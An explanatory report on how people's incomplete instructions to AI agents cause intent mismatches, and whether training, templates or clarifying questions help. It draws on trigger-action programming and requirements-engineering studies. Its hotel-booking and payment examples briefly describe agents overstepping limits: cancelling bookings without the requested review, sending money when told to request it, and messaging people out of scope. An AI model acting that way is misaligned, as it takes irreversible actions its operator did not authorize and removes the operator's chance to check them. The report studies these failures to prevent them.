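# Can Training People to Write Better Specifications Reduce AI Misbehavior?

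## How an instruction becomes an agent's action

An AI agent is an AI model that uses tools to carry out tasks, such as editing files, sending messages or changing database records. People direct agents mostly in ordinary language, and their instructions seldom contain everything they want. The agent fills in the rest, sometimes wrongly. An intent mismatch is any difference between what the person wanted and what the agent did, whatever its cause. Some mismatches begin in the instruction, and an obvious remedy for those is to teach people to write better instructions. Whether that works, and how much misbehavior it could remove, is a question for human-computer interaction, end-user programming (how people who are not programmers get computers to do what they want), requirements engineering (how software teams find out and write down what a system must do) and the agent experiments of 2025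 and 2026.

### The agent and its harness

A language model takes in text and produces text. It can write a request to run a tool, but the software around it, called the harness, has to run the tool. The harness also supplies the model's context (the instruction, the tool descriptions and the record of what has happened so far) and controls when the model may act or ask. According to *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* (2026), a glossary from Hugging Face, a company that hosts open AI models, some engineers separate the "scaffold" of prompts and tool descriptions from the harness, while products such as Claude Code use "harness" for everything except the model. The broad sense suits a study of instructions better because all of that software affects what the agent does with them.

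An agent works in a loop, which She, Liang and Kang (2026) describe in *Safeguarding LLM Agents from Misalignment through Provenance Analysis*. The model reads the request and the context, picks a tool and fills in the tool's parameters. The harness runs the tool and returns the output. The model then calls another tool, asks the user something or gives its final answer. How often a human can step in depends on the settings. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) explains that coding agents offer modes ranging from confirming every action with the user to confirming none, and that in the freest mode only the agent's own judgment can stop an instruction from leading to an irreversible change.

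The same instruction can therefore lead to different actions under different software. For *AM-Bench*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) ran five models in each of four harnesses and found that changing the harness could raise one model's success and lower another's. Strictly speaking, any finding about instructions holds for a particular pairing of model and harness.

### What the operator hands over

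The operator is the person who gives an agent its task and is responsible for the result. Anthropic, Claude's maker, uses the word differently. In *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), "operators" are the companies and individuals who access Claude through its programming interface, typically to build products.

Someone who delegates a task gives away the authority to carry it out and, as Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) point out in *Babysitting AI Agents*, a good deal of discretion over how to do it. This discretion is hard to avoid. In *Toward a Science of Intent*, Armesto and Kolb (2026) break an action into six components: the operation, its object, its content, the role in which someone acts, the tool and the time. "Notify the customer" doesn't specify all six, and could mean drafting a message, sending one, logging the matter or asking for approval.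 Few people would bother to delegate if they had to specify every component each time.

Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *Intelligent AI Delegation*, describe delegation as a transfer of authority together with responsibility and accountability. Present agents receive the authority, but their operators still answer for the results. How much this matters depends on what the agent has access to. Tomašev and colleagues single out reversibility, since sending an email or deleting a database calls for tighter control than drafting an email that can be discarded.

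### From intent to result

Suppose a conference organizer has 300 hotel rooms on hold, a waiting list, and an agent with access to the booking system. The organizer types, "Cancel the stale bookings." The organizer wants to give the rooms of people who missed the payment deadline to people on the waiting list. Speakers should keep their rooms, but the conference pays for those after the event, so the system lists them as unpaid too.

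The process starts with the organizer's intention, and it can fail there. Donald Norman's model of how people use machines runs from setting a goal, through forming an intention and acting, to judging the outcome. Subramonyam, Pea and colleagues (2023) argue in *Bridging the Gulf of Envisioning* that interface research mostly took forming an intention for granted, and that language models make it the hard part. People may not know what the task should be, how to instruct the model to do it, or what to expect back and how to judge it. For example, the organizer may never have decided what should happen to a guest who has paid half, in which case no wording of the instruction can convey that decision.

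The operator then puts part of the intent into words. The specification is everything the operator states about the task, and a requirement is any condition that the result or the agent's conduct must meet. Huang and colleagues sort the contents of a specification into goal, context and constraints. The goal covers the final state and what counts as finished. Context covers the records, inputs and sources to work from. Constraints limit what the agent may do along the way, for example by stating which actions need approval and what it must leave alone. The instruction "Cancel the stale bookings" has a rough goal, almost no context and no constraints.

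The agent reads these words together with whatever else the harness supplies, including tool descriptions, earlier messages and the booking records. Askell and colleagues want Claude to read requests "neither too literally nor too liberally". In their example, changing an essay's content when someone asked for better flow would be reading the request too liberally. An agent that looked only for bookings with the status "stale", found none and stopped would be reading too literally.

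Next, the agent fills the gaps in the instruction, as developers design it to do. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes a model that fills in details while carefully controlling side effects, and concedes that the model rarely knows a user's full situation or intent. The *Model Spec* itself (2025) asks for caution when the user's goals are unclear, especially about irreversible losses. With the bookings, a cautious agent could mark the rooms for cancellation but keep them until the organizer has checked.

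The agent may also ask a clarifying question, which requests missing information or permission before it acts. Checking a tool's output does not count. An agent can fail to ask, or ask about something trivial and miss what matters. It can also ask so often that the answers lose their value. Ji and colleagues cite Anthropic's figure that Claude Code users approve 93% of permission prompts. Many of those approvals are surely right, but a person who approves that often may not be reading the prompts closely.

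Several errors by an agent can cause much the same damage. She and colleagues describe an agent that is told to "request $30" from someone and instead calls the tool that sends money. An agent may also choose the right tool but give it the wrong amount or recipient. The instruction is clear in both of these cases. In a third, the instruction is vague and the agent acts on one reading of it, as when a user asks it to "handle" some pending requests and it pays overdue tickets.

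An out-of-scope action is one that the operator's instruction did not authorize, whether or not it does harm. If the agent freed some rooms and then wrote to the waiting list to offer them, the message would be out of scope even if the organizer was delighted. OpenAI similarly requires its models to stay within the scope agreed with the user, even when going outside it seems to be in the user's interest.

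Last, the operator checks the result, often by reading the agent's own account of it. "I have cancelled 47 stale bookings" would be true under any reading of "stale", so it gives the organizer no reason to look further. Mittal and colleagues surveyed 73 experienced agent users, who considered the failures they rated most severe to be the hardest to notice. The survey measured perceptions and did not test whether people miss such failures in practice, but it is still a reason not to rely on inspection to catch what the instruction left out.

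### Four ways to lose a hotel room

Suppose the agent takes "stale" to mean unpaid after the deadline, as the organizer intended. It cancels 47 bookings, 12 of which belong to speakers. Nobody had given it a list of protected bookings. This is an omission error, in which the specification lacks a requirement that the task needed.

Now suppose the agent takes "stale" to mean that nobody has touched the record for three months, a common use of the word in databases. It cancels the bookings of people who booked early and paid at once, because nobody has had reason to open their records since. The requirement is in the text but has two readings, so this is a commission error, a class that also includes requirements that are wrong or contradict each other.

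A more careful organizer writes: "Cancel bookings still unpaid after 1 September. Leave every name on the attached speaker list alone. Show me the cancellations before you make them." The agent cancels bookings immediately, without showing the organizer anything. This is disobedience, which here means that the action violates a clear instruction, and implies nothing about motive.

Finally, the agent gets the same careful instruction and tries to follow it, but lacks the skill. It matches payments to bookings by surname and mixes up two guests called Chen. It shows the organizer a plausible list and, with the organizer's approval, cancels the booking of the one who paid. Armesto and Kolb call this kind of failure "undersearch", where the task is clear and the solution is bad. Mittal and colleagues don't count failures that come purely from limited capability as delegation failures.

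The four cases look the same at the hotel's front desk, where a guest arrives and there is no room. Only the missing list and the double meaning of "stale" are specification failures, meaning a better instruction would have prevented them.

That test does not determine blame. If the booking records had a field marked "speaker", most human assistants would have hesitated before cancelling the keynote's room, and it is fair to say the agent should have too. Askell and colleagues expect Claude to respect standards that a user might not mention even if asked to spell out their goals. On that view, the cancellation also reflects a shortcoming of the agent, and improving the agent would have been another way to prevent it. By contrast, Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* describes test tasks that asked for a script without naming a file path, while the scoring assumed a particular one,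 so an agent could fail "through no fault of its own".

### Underspecified, ambiguous, disobeyed

An instruction is underspecified when it and its context leave open several courses of action, not all of which the operator would accept. She and colleagues distinguish this from ambiguity, in which a word or sentence has more than one meaning. Underspecification also depends on context, so the same sentence can be underspecified in one setting and complete in another. If the booking system carries a note that defines "stale" as unpaid after the deadline, the word is still ambiguous in English, but the agent knows which bookings the organizer means. Conversely, "cancel the unpaid bookings" has a plain meaning but leaves open what to do about the speakers. Huang and colleagues use "underspecification" more broadly, to cover both ambiguous and missing information. The two usages are largely compatible,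 because an ambiguity leaves an instruction underspecified when nothing in the context resolves it.

So nobody can tell from a prompt's text alone whether it is underspecified. A course that only taught people to write more might have them repeat what the agent could already see and still leave out the speakers. Disobedience is different because the words and context together had already settled what the agent should do.

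### Three remedies, and what would count as evidence

Training teaches operators to notice what an agent will need and to write it down, a habit they can take from one task to the next. A template provides a written reminder, such as a line for things that must not change, which would probably have led the organizer to think of the speakers. The operator fills in that line with a scope statement, which says what the agent may and may not touch. OpenAI suggests something similar, a record with fields for permitted tools, a latest time and a maximum cost. With clarifying questions, the agent asks about a gap when it meets one, such as "Twelve of these belong to speakers. Cancel them too?" The operator then doesn't have to foresee everything, provided the agent notices that there is something to ask. None of these remedies is meant to address the broken limit or the two Chens, although a well-placed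 question might catch either by luck.

To show that a remedy measurably reduces mismatches, a study needs a comparison group and must measure the agent's actions as well as the text of the prompt. Ji and colleagues show how to set up the comparison, though they varied the instructions themselves and trained nobody. They wrote 32 versions of the instruction for each of 69 kinds of task, 2,208 prompts in all, and kept the environment, the tools and the correct action the same throughout. A program then compared the state of the system before and after each run against lists of what should have changed and what had to stay the same. A study of training could randomly assign half of a group of organizers to a course, have everyone direct the same agent on the same bookings, and count the wrong cancellations. Without the untrained half, researchers could mistake the effect of a new model release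 or of practice for an effect of the course.

Scores for the prompts alone would show that people had learned something, but not that agents behaved differently. An agent may have inferred an added requirement anyway, or may ignore it. The evaluation therefore has to check what the agent did, not just what it reported. In Anthropic's example, an agent says it has booked a flight, and the check is whether the reservation exists in the database. The evaluation also has to measure whether the agent finished the task, since an agent can stay within its limits by doing nothing. Huang and colleagues score completion and compliance separately and call a run successful only if it passes on both. Tests need to be repeated because agents vary from run to run. By Anthropic's arithmetic, an agent that succeeds on 75% of attempts will succeed three times in a row only about 42% of the time.

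Even perfect training in writing specifications can prevent only the mismatches that begin in the instruction. If half of all mismatches began there, and training prevented a third of those, the total would fall by a sixth.

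## Why people leave out what a machine needs

People left things out of written instructions long before they wrote them for AI agents. In *Natural language programming* (Miller, 1981), a study published by IBM, 14 college students who had never programmed imagined they were clerks in a personnel office. They had to write step-by-step instructions for a new clerk to handle six requests, such as listing everyone over 50 who earned more than eight dollars an hour. Almost all of them were reluctant. They told Miller that the problems were straightforward and needed little explanation. They began typing soon after seeing each problem and hardly edited what they wrote.

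Miller counted the actions that the 14 students left out of what they wrote. Together, they left out one action in each of the two simplest searches, 13 in a harder one, and 54 in the hardest, or almost four per student. The hardest search asked for people who met either of two pairs of conditions, with the facts spread over all three files. Students often forgot to include the step of looking up an employee's number. Two of the files were sorted by name and the third by employee number, so a clerk who had only a name needed to find the number before opening the third.

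Students left out steps even when the task was easy. Working out everyone's pay for the last period took only simple arithmetic, yet students made 17 omissions, mostly by failing to mention finding the hourly wage or multiplying it by the hours. Miller attributes this to students seeing the calculation as a single act, with no parts to describe.

Students who included a condition wrote what to do if it held, but never what to do if it didn't. Nobody wrote a step for an exception, such as an employee whose record is missing. In addition, 42% of the references to records, files and other data made sense only with information from outside the step they appeared in.

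Miller could not tell whether the students had a complete procedure in mind and failed to write it down, or never had one. This difference is important for training because practice in writing can help someone who has already worked out the whole procedure, but someone who hasn't needs to think harder about the task. Some of the 102 missing actions might also have made no difference, since Miller judged the texts against a full solution and no clerk carried them out.

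Later studies found that people readily describe the behavior of programs in rules that begin with "if" or "when". Andrao, whose doctoral thesis reviews this research, reports that Pane, Ratanamahatana and Myers (2001) saw both children and adults do this. Dey and colleagues (2006) collected 371 descriptions of home automation from 20 non-programmers, and 95% took the form of such rules. Every participant used "if" and "when" interchangeably.

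### The kitchen light

Trigger-action programming builds on that habit. The user picks a trigger and an action, and the software performs the action whenever the trigger occurs, as in "if the door opens, send me a notification." Services such as IFTTT (short for "if this, then that") and Zapier work this way. The software adds nothing to the user's rules, so they are a good place to see what people leave out.

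Andrao gives an example of a rule that looks complete: if someone is in the kitchen and it is dark outside, switch on the light. Suppose a woman walks into her kitchen at six, darkness falls at half past six, and she leaves at seven. If the software checks the rule only when somebody comes in, it detects daylight at six and does nothing, so she is left cooking in the dark. If it also checks when the daylight fades, the light comes on at half past six, as she wanted. But the rule doesn't include an instruction to switch the light off, so it stays on all night after she leaves.

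She needs another rule, perhaps one that turns the light off when the kitchen is empty. Few people would think to tell a house guest to do that. She also has to decide, perhaps for the first time, whether the light should go out when she leaves for a minute to answer the door.

The example depends on the distinction between events and states that Huang and Cakmak (2015) drew in *Supporting mental model accuracy in trigger-action programming*. An event happens at a moment, like someone entering the kitchen, whereas a state lasts, like someone being there. Actions differ similarly. Sending an email is over at once, but a light stays on until something turns it off. In two user studies, Huang and Cakmak found that people interpreted the same rules inconsistently and made errors when writing rules to produce a behavior they were given.

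Palekar, Fernandes and Roesner (2019), in *Analysis of the Susceptibility of Smart Home Programming Interfaces to End User Error*, call the missing "off" rule a lack of action reversal. All eight commercial platforms they checked accepted it, which shows how easily the error gets through, but not how often people make it. They also asked which errors software could catch. A program can detect that one rule turns a light on and no rule turns it off, but it can't tell whether the owner wants the light on all night. If a homeowner writes a rule to lock the front and back doors at nine and forgets the basement door, a program can't detect the omission from the rules.

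People sometimes leave out what a machine needs partly because the forms they fill in have no place for it. In an online survey described by Andrao, Ur and colleagues (2014) asked 318 people what they would like a smart home to do. About 63% of the 1,590 answers translated easily into trigger-action rules, but roughly a fifth of those needed more than one trigger or action. IFTTT didn't allow multiple triggers or multiple actions when Palekar and colleagues examined it in 2019.

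A rule can also fail because its writer didn't say that it should run only once. Trigger-action software may check its rules repeatedly, so a rule to order a pizza when its owner is within a mile of a pizza shop can place many orders. *How Users Interpret Bugs in Trigger-Action Programming* (Brackenbury et al., 2019) gives this example and reports a study in which 153 people were shown ready-made rules, half of them containing one of ten kinds of bug. Most kinds of bug made it harder for people to predict what the rule would do. Participants made mistakes even though they only had to work out how a machine would carry out someone else's rule, without having to put an intention of their own into words.

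How well people do depends heavily on the task. In one survey, 447 users were asked to write policies for smart homes, which state what the devices should or shouldn't do. For some scenarios more than 90% wrote an appropriate policy, and for others nobody did, so we can learn little from those others about who writes carefully. How people state what they want also matters. Novices made significantly fewer mistakes with AutoTap, a system that turns statements about desired behavior into rules, than when they wrote the rules themselves.

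### Why the gap is hard to see

A person who already knows what an instruction means has trouble reading it as anyone else would. Keysar and Henly tested this in *Speakers' Overestimation of Their Effectiveness* (2002). Speakers said ambiguous sentences aloud, trying to convey one particular meaning to a listener. In "Angela killed the man with the gun", for example, either Angela or the man could have had the gun. The speakers tended to overestimate how often their listeners understood them. Participants who knew the intended meaning but did not have to convey it showed no systematic overestimate.

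The experiment dealt with double meanings, so it applies most directly to commission errors, such as the word "stale" in the hotel bookings example. Applying it to omissions takes a small further inference. The conference organizer knows that speakers pay after the event, so the instruction to cancel stale bookings seems complete.

People also leave things out because listeners can normally infer them. The philosopher Paul Grice argued in *Logic and Conversation* (1975) that people in conversation assume they are cooperating, which includes giving as much information as the purpose requires and no more. Someone who tells a stranded driver that there is a garage round the corner implies that it is probably open. Adding that it sells petrol and that the driver may walk there would be odd, or even insulting. The students in Miller's study thought the tasks needed little explanation, so by this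 standard they were being polite to the new clerk by leaving details out.

Grice analyzed conversation but did not run an experiment. In *Grounding in Communication* (1991), Clark and Brennan described how people keep a conversation on track by working together to make sure they understand each other well enough for their purpose, which they call grounding. People nod, ask questions, repeat a name, or correct a wrong guess. They tend to start with a rough remark because making one and then repairing it often takes less effort than composing a perfect one.

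Schober and Clark (1989) measured how much it helps listeners to be able to clear up misunderstandings. One person described abstract figures so that another could put them in order, while a third person listened. The third person heard every word but could not speak, and identified the figures less accurately than the second, who could. When an operator types one line to an agent and then leaves, the agent is in much the same position as the third person, unless it stops to ask.

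Even a writer who allows for the reader's ignorance has to guess how a machine will interpret the words. Subramonyam and colleagues treat this as part of the difficulty of working with language models, and trigger-action research has tested, in a controlled study, whether explaining how the machine works helps. In *Improving Mental Models in IoT End-User Development*, Zancanaro, Gallitto and colleagues (2022) gave people eight scenarios, each with a goal and a set of rules, and asked whether the rules would achieve the goal. Some participants had read how the software repeatedly checks its rules, while others had read only what rules look like and how to combine their parts. Those given the fuller explanation were somewhat better at spotting rules that would fail.

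Zancanaro and colleagues also changed the wording of some rules, using "when" for events and "while" for states instead of "if" for both. People understood these rules better, but other findings suggest that changing these words may not be enough. *Making trigger-action rules more comprehensible*, a study with 85 non-programmers, found that participants liked "when" for events, but the word may not help them tell events from states any better than "if" does. In *Language and Temporal Aspects* (2023), a smaller qualitative study, the verb form and the order of the clauses also seemed to affect what people expected a rule to do. Andrao notes that participants in the interview part of Zancanaro and colleagues' research still had trouble telling events from states, even with the better wording.

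### Early prompts and their revision

With language models, people no longer had to fill in forms and could write what they liked. *Why Johnny Can't Prompt* (Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues, 2023) used GPT-3, which is now outdated, but it remains a useful record of what people do when an instruction fails. Ten people with little or no experience of writing prompts tried to improve a chatbot that talked a user through a recipe. They made changes as ideas occurred to them and seldom tested systematically. They tended to consider a problem solved if a change worked in one conversation, and often gave up on an idea after one failure. Many instructed the chatbot as they would a person, and were reluctant to include examples of good replies even though examples could help.

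Some of their trouble came from GPT-3, which was far more sensitive to wording than current models are. But their habit of drawing a conclusion from a single trial didn't come from the model, and it will mislead anyone who works with a system whose output varies from run to run.

Confusion between events and states persists when people build automation rules by talking to a chatbot. Andrao describes a study in which ten people made 40 rules with a chatbot called RuleBot, and 20 of the rules contained an error in the choice between event and state. RuleBot identified triggers partly by the words "if", "while" and "when", but people tend to use "if" and "when" interchangeably. The errors therefore came partly from the users' wording and partly from designers who expected these words to mark a distinction that ordinary speech doesn't make. In a study with 16 people, Gallo and colleagues (2024)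 again found that ambiguous wording could lead the system to swap an event for a state.

Revising instructions by trial and error is even less useful with agents, because people may not see a failure when it happens. A user of the recipe chatbot could read a bad reply within seconds and try again, but an operator whose agent has cancelled the wrong hotel rooms may first hear about it from a guest.

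### When leaving things out makes sense

This doesn't mean that instructions should contain everything. Miller read two steps from a student's procedure to about two dozen people with no training in programming: see if the person is older than 50, and write the name on a list. When Miller asked what they would do if the person was younger, almost all of them replied that of course they would go on to the next person. That step wasn't in the text, but they knew how people go through a list. Miller compares this to the instructions on a shampoo bottle, which end with "repeat" and include no stopping point, though people stop anyway.

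When the reader shares the context, leaving things out saves time for both writer and reader, and a long instruction can bury the line that matters. The case for brevity is stronger with language models than it was with trigger-action software, because the models have learned much of what people usually mean. If someone asks a current agent to make sure the kitchen is lit in the evening, it will probably work out that the light should go off at night.

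A reader also needs local knowledge. Miller's volunteers could fill their gap from general experience, but that would not have been enough to work out that this company keeps retired employees in the same files and wants them left off every list. In the hotel example, anyone may know that speakers matter to a conference, but only somebody familiar with this one knows that its speakers pay late. Local facts, exceptions and recent decisions are the things an outsider is least likely to guess and an insider is least likely to think of writing down, because everyone in the office already knows them.

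Omissions also differ in whether the reader will notice them. Miller's students often left out the step of looking up an employee's number, but a clerk who had only a name and a file sorted by number would see at once that something was missing. A missing constraint usually doesn't interrupt the work. If the agent isn't told to keep the speakers' rooms, it cancels them along with the others, and the booking system confirms each cancellation. The number of omissions alone is therefore a poor guide to the damage. Most of the omissions in Miller's hardest task may have been harmless to a sensible clerk, while one forgotten exemption can spoil a task even when the instructions are otherwise complete.

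As a rough rule, a requirement is worth writing down when the chance that the agent will guess wrong, multiplied by the cost of the wrong guess, exceeds the effort of writing it. If a mistaken cancellation costs 400 dollars to put right and the agent has a one in twenty chance of making it, the expected loss is 20 dollars, which easily justifies a sentence that takes ten seconds to write. But the operator has to estimate the chance, and Keysar and Henly's speakers got a closely related estimate wrong, in the direction that makes the extra sentence look unnecessary. The argument from efficiency is sound, but people who rely on it will tend to leave out too much.

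### What practice changes and what it doesn't

Some of these causes look like gaps in knowledge, which teaching can fill. Someone who doesn't know that software checks its rules repeatedly can learn it in a minute, and Zancanaro and colleagues' results suggest that explaining it helps somewhat. People can also learn to write more complex rules. Andrao reports that in a study by Ur and colleagues with 266 participants, users quickly learned to combine several triggers in one rule, whether or not they had programmed before. It should be possible to teach people to ask, for every instruction, when the action ends, what should happen otherwise, and what must stay the same. Studies that test such teaching with language models are recent, and an effect measured on rules for lights may not carry over to these models.

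Other causes of omission persist even among experienced people. Nandi and Ernst ran a tool called TrigGen on 96 rules that users had written for openHAB, a home automation platform that Palekar and colleagues describe as intended for technically skilled programmers. It found that 80% of the rules had fewer triggers than they needed to behave correctly. TrigGen inferred the necessary triggers from each rule's actions, without information about what the writers wanted, so some of them may have been content with the rule they had. Still, a rate anywhere near that high would be surprising if technical skill were enough to prevent omissions.

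Changing the language people write in may help both programmers and non-programmers. In *CCBL*, Terrier, Demeure and Caffiau (2017) asked 21 adults, 11 of them experienced programmers, to express four increasingly complex household behaviors in two languages. One used the common style of events, conditions and actions, and the other was organized around contexts, the situations in which a behavior should apply. Participants made significantly fewer errors with the context-based language. One likely reason is that describing when a behavior applies also specifies when it ends. For example, saying that the light should be on while someone is in the kitchen also means that it should go off when the kitchen is empty.

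Knowing a subject well can make it harder to write for someone who doesn't. In *The Curse of Expertise* (1999), Pamela Hinds asked people to predict how long novices would need for a complex task. Those with more expertise underestimated the time and made worse predictions, and techniques meant to correct the bias did little to help them. Hinds didn't study instructions, but an expert who can't see where a beginner will struggle is likely to have trouble seeing what an agent lacks. Writers also can't state some requirements at the outset, because people discover them only when they see a result.

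Miller thought changing any of this would be "akin to asking people to change the way they walk and talk". That seems too pessimistic about the parts that depend on knowing how the machine works. Hinds's results suggest that warning people about the bias itself would achieve little. Having someone else read the specification might help more, because in Keysar and Henly's experiment, people who knew what the speaker meant but had not tried to say it themselves didn't systematically overestimate how clear it was, unlike the speakers.

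## What requirements engineering knows about missing requirements

Software teams rarely rely on a single author to write a correct specification. They interview the people who will use or pay for the system, settle conflicts between them, write down what the system must do, and have colleagues check the specification before anyone builds from it. This work is called requirements engineering, and its practitioners use "elicitation" to mean interviews and other ways of finding out what people need. Some companies keep records of what went wrong, so researchers can count missing requirements in real projects.

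### Kinds of defect

In *Requirements Defects over a Project Lifetime*, Langenfeld, Post and Podelski analyzed 588 defects that Bosch engineers recorded over four and a half years while developing a voltage converter for hybrid cars. They sorted the defects into classes using IEEE 830, a standard that lists the qualities of a good specification. Four of these classes matter most for instructions to agents.

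| Defect | Example from the project | Number recorded | Average hours to fix if the first review missed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incomplete | A requirement for the cooling fan lacks the note that it applies only to models with a fan | 154 | 17 |
| Incorrect | A provisional value, entered so that a test could run, stays in place after the real one arrives | 205 | 12 |
| Ambiguous | The word "average" appears without the set of samples to average | 48 | 11 |
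| Inconsistent | Sixteen requirements in different documents set clashing conditions for error signals | 31 | 29 |

An incomplete requirement is an omission error, and the other three are commission errors. The remaining 150 defects were problems such as requirements that nobody could test or trace to their origin. The repair times are based on few cases, including only nine of inconsistency.

Thirty-four of the omissions concerned variants of the product, and in every one an engineer had forgotten a special case, as with the fan. The conference organizer who forgets the speakers makes the same mistake. Another 18 were values that nobody had entered in a database. A program can find those by looking for blanks, but it can't find a missing "only if there is a fan" that way, because the sentence reads well without it.

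Omissions made up 26% of the defects at Bosch. In *Preventing Requirement Defects*, Lauesen and Vinter found a much higher share in a product from Brüel & Kjær, a Danish maker of sound-measuring equipment. They examined a quarter of the roughly 800 problems that programmers, testers, marketing staff and customers had reported. Slightly more than half concerned requirements, and about 60% of those came from demands that nobody had stated. The two projects differed in size and the researchers defined defects differently, but another likely reason for the gap is that engineers found most of the Bosch defects by reviewing documents, whereas the Danish reports came from people trying out the product. A reviewer can check a document only against itself and against what the reviewer already knows. The same is true of an operator who rereads a prompt before sending it.

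### What omissions cost

The later the Bosch engineers found a defect, the longer it took to fix. Defects found in early reviews took three to five hours on average, and those found during vehicle testing took 23. These figures probably understate the harm from missing requirements. Lauesen and Vinter saw few expensive repairs, because developers often rejected problems they learned of late and left users to live with the inconvenience.

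Detailed records of this kind cover single projects, so researchers also survey practitioners. *Naming the Pain in Requirements Engineering* (Méndez Fernández, Wagner and colleagues, 2016) reports the NaPiRE survey of 2014 and 2015, which asked people at 228 companies in ten countries to pick their five most critical problems from a list of 21. Incomplete or hidden requirements came first, with 109 votes (48%), and 43 respondents considered them a major cause of project failure. Poor communication with the customer got 93 votes, and overly abstract requirements and changing goals got 76 each. Incomplete requirements were among the top three problems for small, medium and large companies, whether they planned everything in advance or worked in short rounds, revising as they went.

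The survey shows that practitioners in very different companies complain about the same problem. It doesn't show how many requirements were missing, or whether the failed projects would have succeeded with better ones. The researchers invited one respondent from each company, and developers may remember what customers failed to mention better than what they themselves misread. Méndez Fernández and colleagues acknowledge that surveys reveal only perceptions. *Req-Space* (2026), a study of visual tools for reviewing requirements, cites the survey as evidence of the problem but adds that such findings don't measure whether reviews work.

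The respondents most often blamed incomplete requirements on weak qualifications and lack of experience among the people handling them. Each of these made up only about 9% of the 91 stated causes, or some eight mentions. This is enough to make training worth testing, but it doesn't show how much training would help.

### Why requirements stay hidden

Lauesen and Vinter traced how requirements got lost on their way to the programmers. In 45 cases, nobody passed the requirement on. Of these, 21 had been recognized and then ignored or forgotten, while nobody had recognized the other 24, even though they were part of the users' work. Unrecognized requirements often rest on tacit knowledge, which skilled people use without noticing and so don't think to mention. The organizer's knowledge that speakers pay late could easily be tacit. Watching people work or asking them about a particular case may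 bring out such knowledge, but asking them to write down everything they know does little to help.

Other requirements are missing because people disagree. In another 24 cases, the programmers knew of an unwritten demand but built the wrong thing, in 15 of them because they couldn't reconcile demands that conflicted or seemed to. Suppose the conference treasurer wants every unpaid room released, while the program chair wants the speakers to keep theirs. The organizer can't write a good instruction until the two agree. A vague instruction may suit everybody for a while because it lets them put off the argument.

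People form some requirements only after they see a result. Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024) observed this in *Who Validates the Validators?*, a study of nine practitioners who used language models in their work. The participants judged how well a model extracted names from tweets by choosing criteria for a good output and marking individual outputs as good or bad. The model is now outdated, but the study is still useful for what it shows about the participants.

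Five of the nine participants wanted to add criteria when they saw a new type of bad output, and the same five reinterpreted criteria they already had. For example, two participants first rejected any output containing an item that was not a proper noun, but later accepted outputs in which most items were. Shankar and colleagues call this "criteria drift". Participants had to grade outputs to find out what criteria they were grading by. As one of them said, "I think it's hard to know until you see it."

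A rule about hashtags caused similar trouble. All the participants wanted to keep hashtags out of the output, but one meant that the model should ignore a tag such as #Nike altogether, while another wanted the name Nike without the symbol. The first participant refined the rule only after grading several outputs.

People who change their criteria may not be discovering what they want. *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs* (2024) also found that people changed their criteria as they reviewed outputs, and asks how far they were merely responding to the examples in front of them. Some of their earlier concerns faded, perhaps because the examples narrowed their attention. The two participants who relaxed the rule about proper nouns may have realized that they didn't need perfection, or they may have settled for what the model was giving them. This affects how mismatches are measured,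 because an operator who lowers expectations to fit an agent's work will report fewer mismatches even if the work is no better.

No training lets a person state what they do not yet know. A course can teach operators to expect to discover requirements late and to ask for a sample before committing to the whole task, but they will still discover the missing requirement from the sample. More can be done about requirements that people know but don't think of, because it is easier to recognize a requirement on a list than to come up with it. In Shankar and colleagues' study, a model suggested criteria, and eight of the nine participants were pleasantly surprised to find that the suggestions matched what they wanted.

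### Teaching people to find what is missing

The evidence on whether people can learn to do this better comes mainly from students. In *SAPEER and REVERSESAPEER*, Ferrari, Spoletini and colleagues (2020) randomly divided 43 graduate students into two groups. All of them watched a 20-minute lecture and then spent up to 15 minutes interviewing a tutor, who played a business owner in need of a booking app. One group then watched a lecture about common mistakes and checked recordings of their own interview and another student's for 32 types of mistake. The other group had no such training. Everyone then interviewed a second "owner" with a different business.

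The trained students made fewer mistakes in their second interview, an improvement of about one standard deviation (Cohen's d of 1.04), which researchers usually consider large. But the students who had only practiced also improved, and the difference between the groups was not statistically significant (p = 0.0755). Without this second group, the training would have seemed far more effective than the evidence warrants. However, only 34 students provided usable data, so the experiment could easily have missed a moderate benefit. The students and their peers also did the scoring, and their ratings agreed only loosely with a tutor's (a correlation of 0.31).

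The trained students improved most at ending the interview with a summary, which is a simple rule to follow. They improved much less at asking how the customer would judge success or which features mattered most, although these questions are the most likely to uncover a missing requirement. The students had two weeks for the whole exercise and were not tested later.

Chatbots could at least make practice cheaper. In *A Retrieval-Augmented Automated Stakeholder for Requirements Elicitation Education*, Binkhonain and Alharbi (2026) had 69 students interview a customer played by either a chatbot or a member of the teaching staff from a non-technical field. The students found the human customers more realistic and engaging, but those who interviewed the chatbot asked better questions and identified the system's features more completely. These measures came from the practice interviews, so they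 don't show that the students would do better with their next customer. The paper also describes an earlier evaluation by Debnath and Spoletini, in which 17 undergraduates practiced with a simpler simulated customer. Preliminary results suggested that this practice reduced mistakes in a later live interview.

Another approach is to teach people how mistakes happen. Hu, Carver and colleagues (2017), in *Defect Prevention in Requirements using Human Error Information*, drew on cognitive psychology and found that developers who understood human error better put fewer problems into their own requirements documents. A later classroom experiment, *Using human error information for error prevention*, produced the same result. Careful students probably learn such material better and also write better documents, so the correlation may overstate the teaching's effect. Hinds found that techniques for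 correcting experts' bias did little, but learning to watch for specific slips may be easier than correcting a general bias.

The same research also produced an aid that helps people who inspect specifications trace a fault back to the human error behind it. *Usefulness of a Human Error Identification Tool for Requirements Inspection* (Anu, Walia and colleagues, 2017) reports that the aid was effective, but that identifying the underlying error was difficult. At Bosch, ordinary reviews without such an aid found 509 of the 588 recorded defects, including all 85 problems of wording, such as departures from the project's sentence templates. The reviews missed 19 omissions that were discovered later. Nobody knows how many more remained, and there was no comparable project without reviews.

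### From the classroom to working projects

Evidence that training helps in companies is weaker still. *RAMP*, TechWell's description of a conference talk by John Terzakis, says that untrained authors produce 30 to 50 major defects per page, and that training and mentoring by a coach can cut this about tenfold. This is a practitioner's claim about his own field. It also doesn't separate the effect of courses from that of coaching, and a coach who corrects the drafts could account for much of the improvement. Fewer defects in the specification also don't necessarily mean fewer in the product. *Software requirements quality* (2020) reports findings from Intel that challenged managers' assumptions about how the two are related.

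Lauesen and Vinter took the defects they had found and estimated how many each of 44 techniques would have prevented, and at what cost. They judged only about ten techniques worth considering. Developers on a new project at Brüel & Kjær adopted two of them. They studied users' tasks directly, and they tested mock-ups of the screens with potential users before programming anything.

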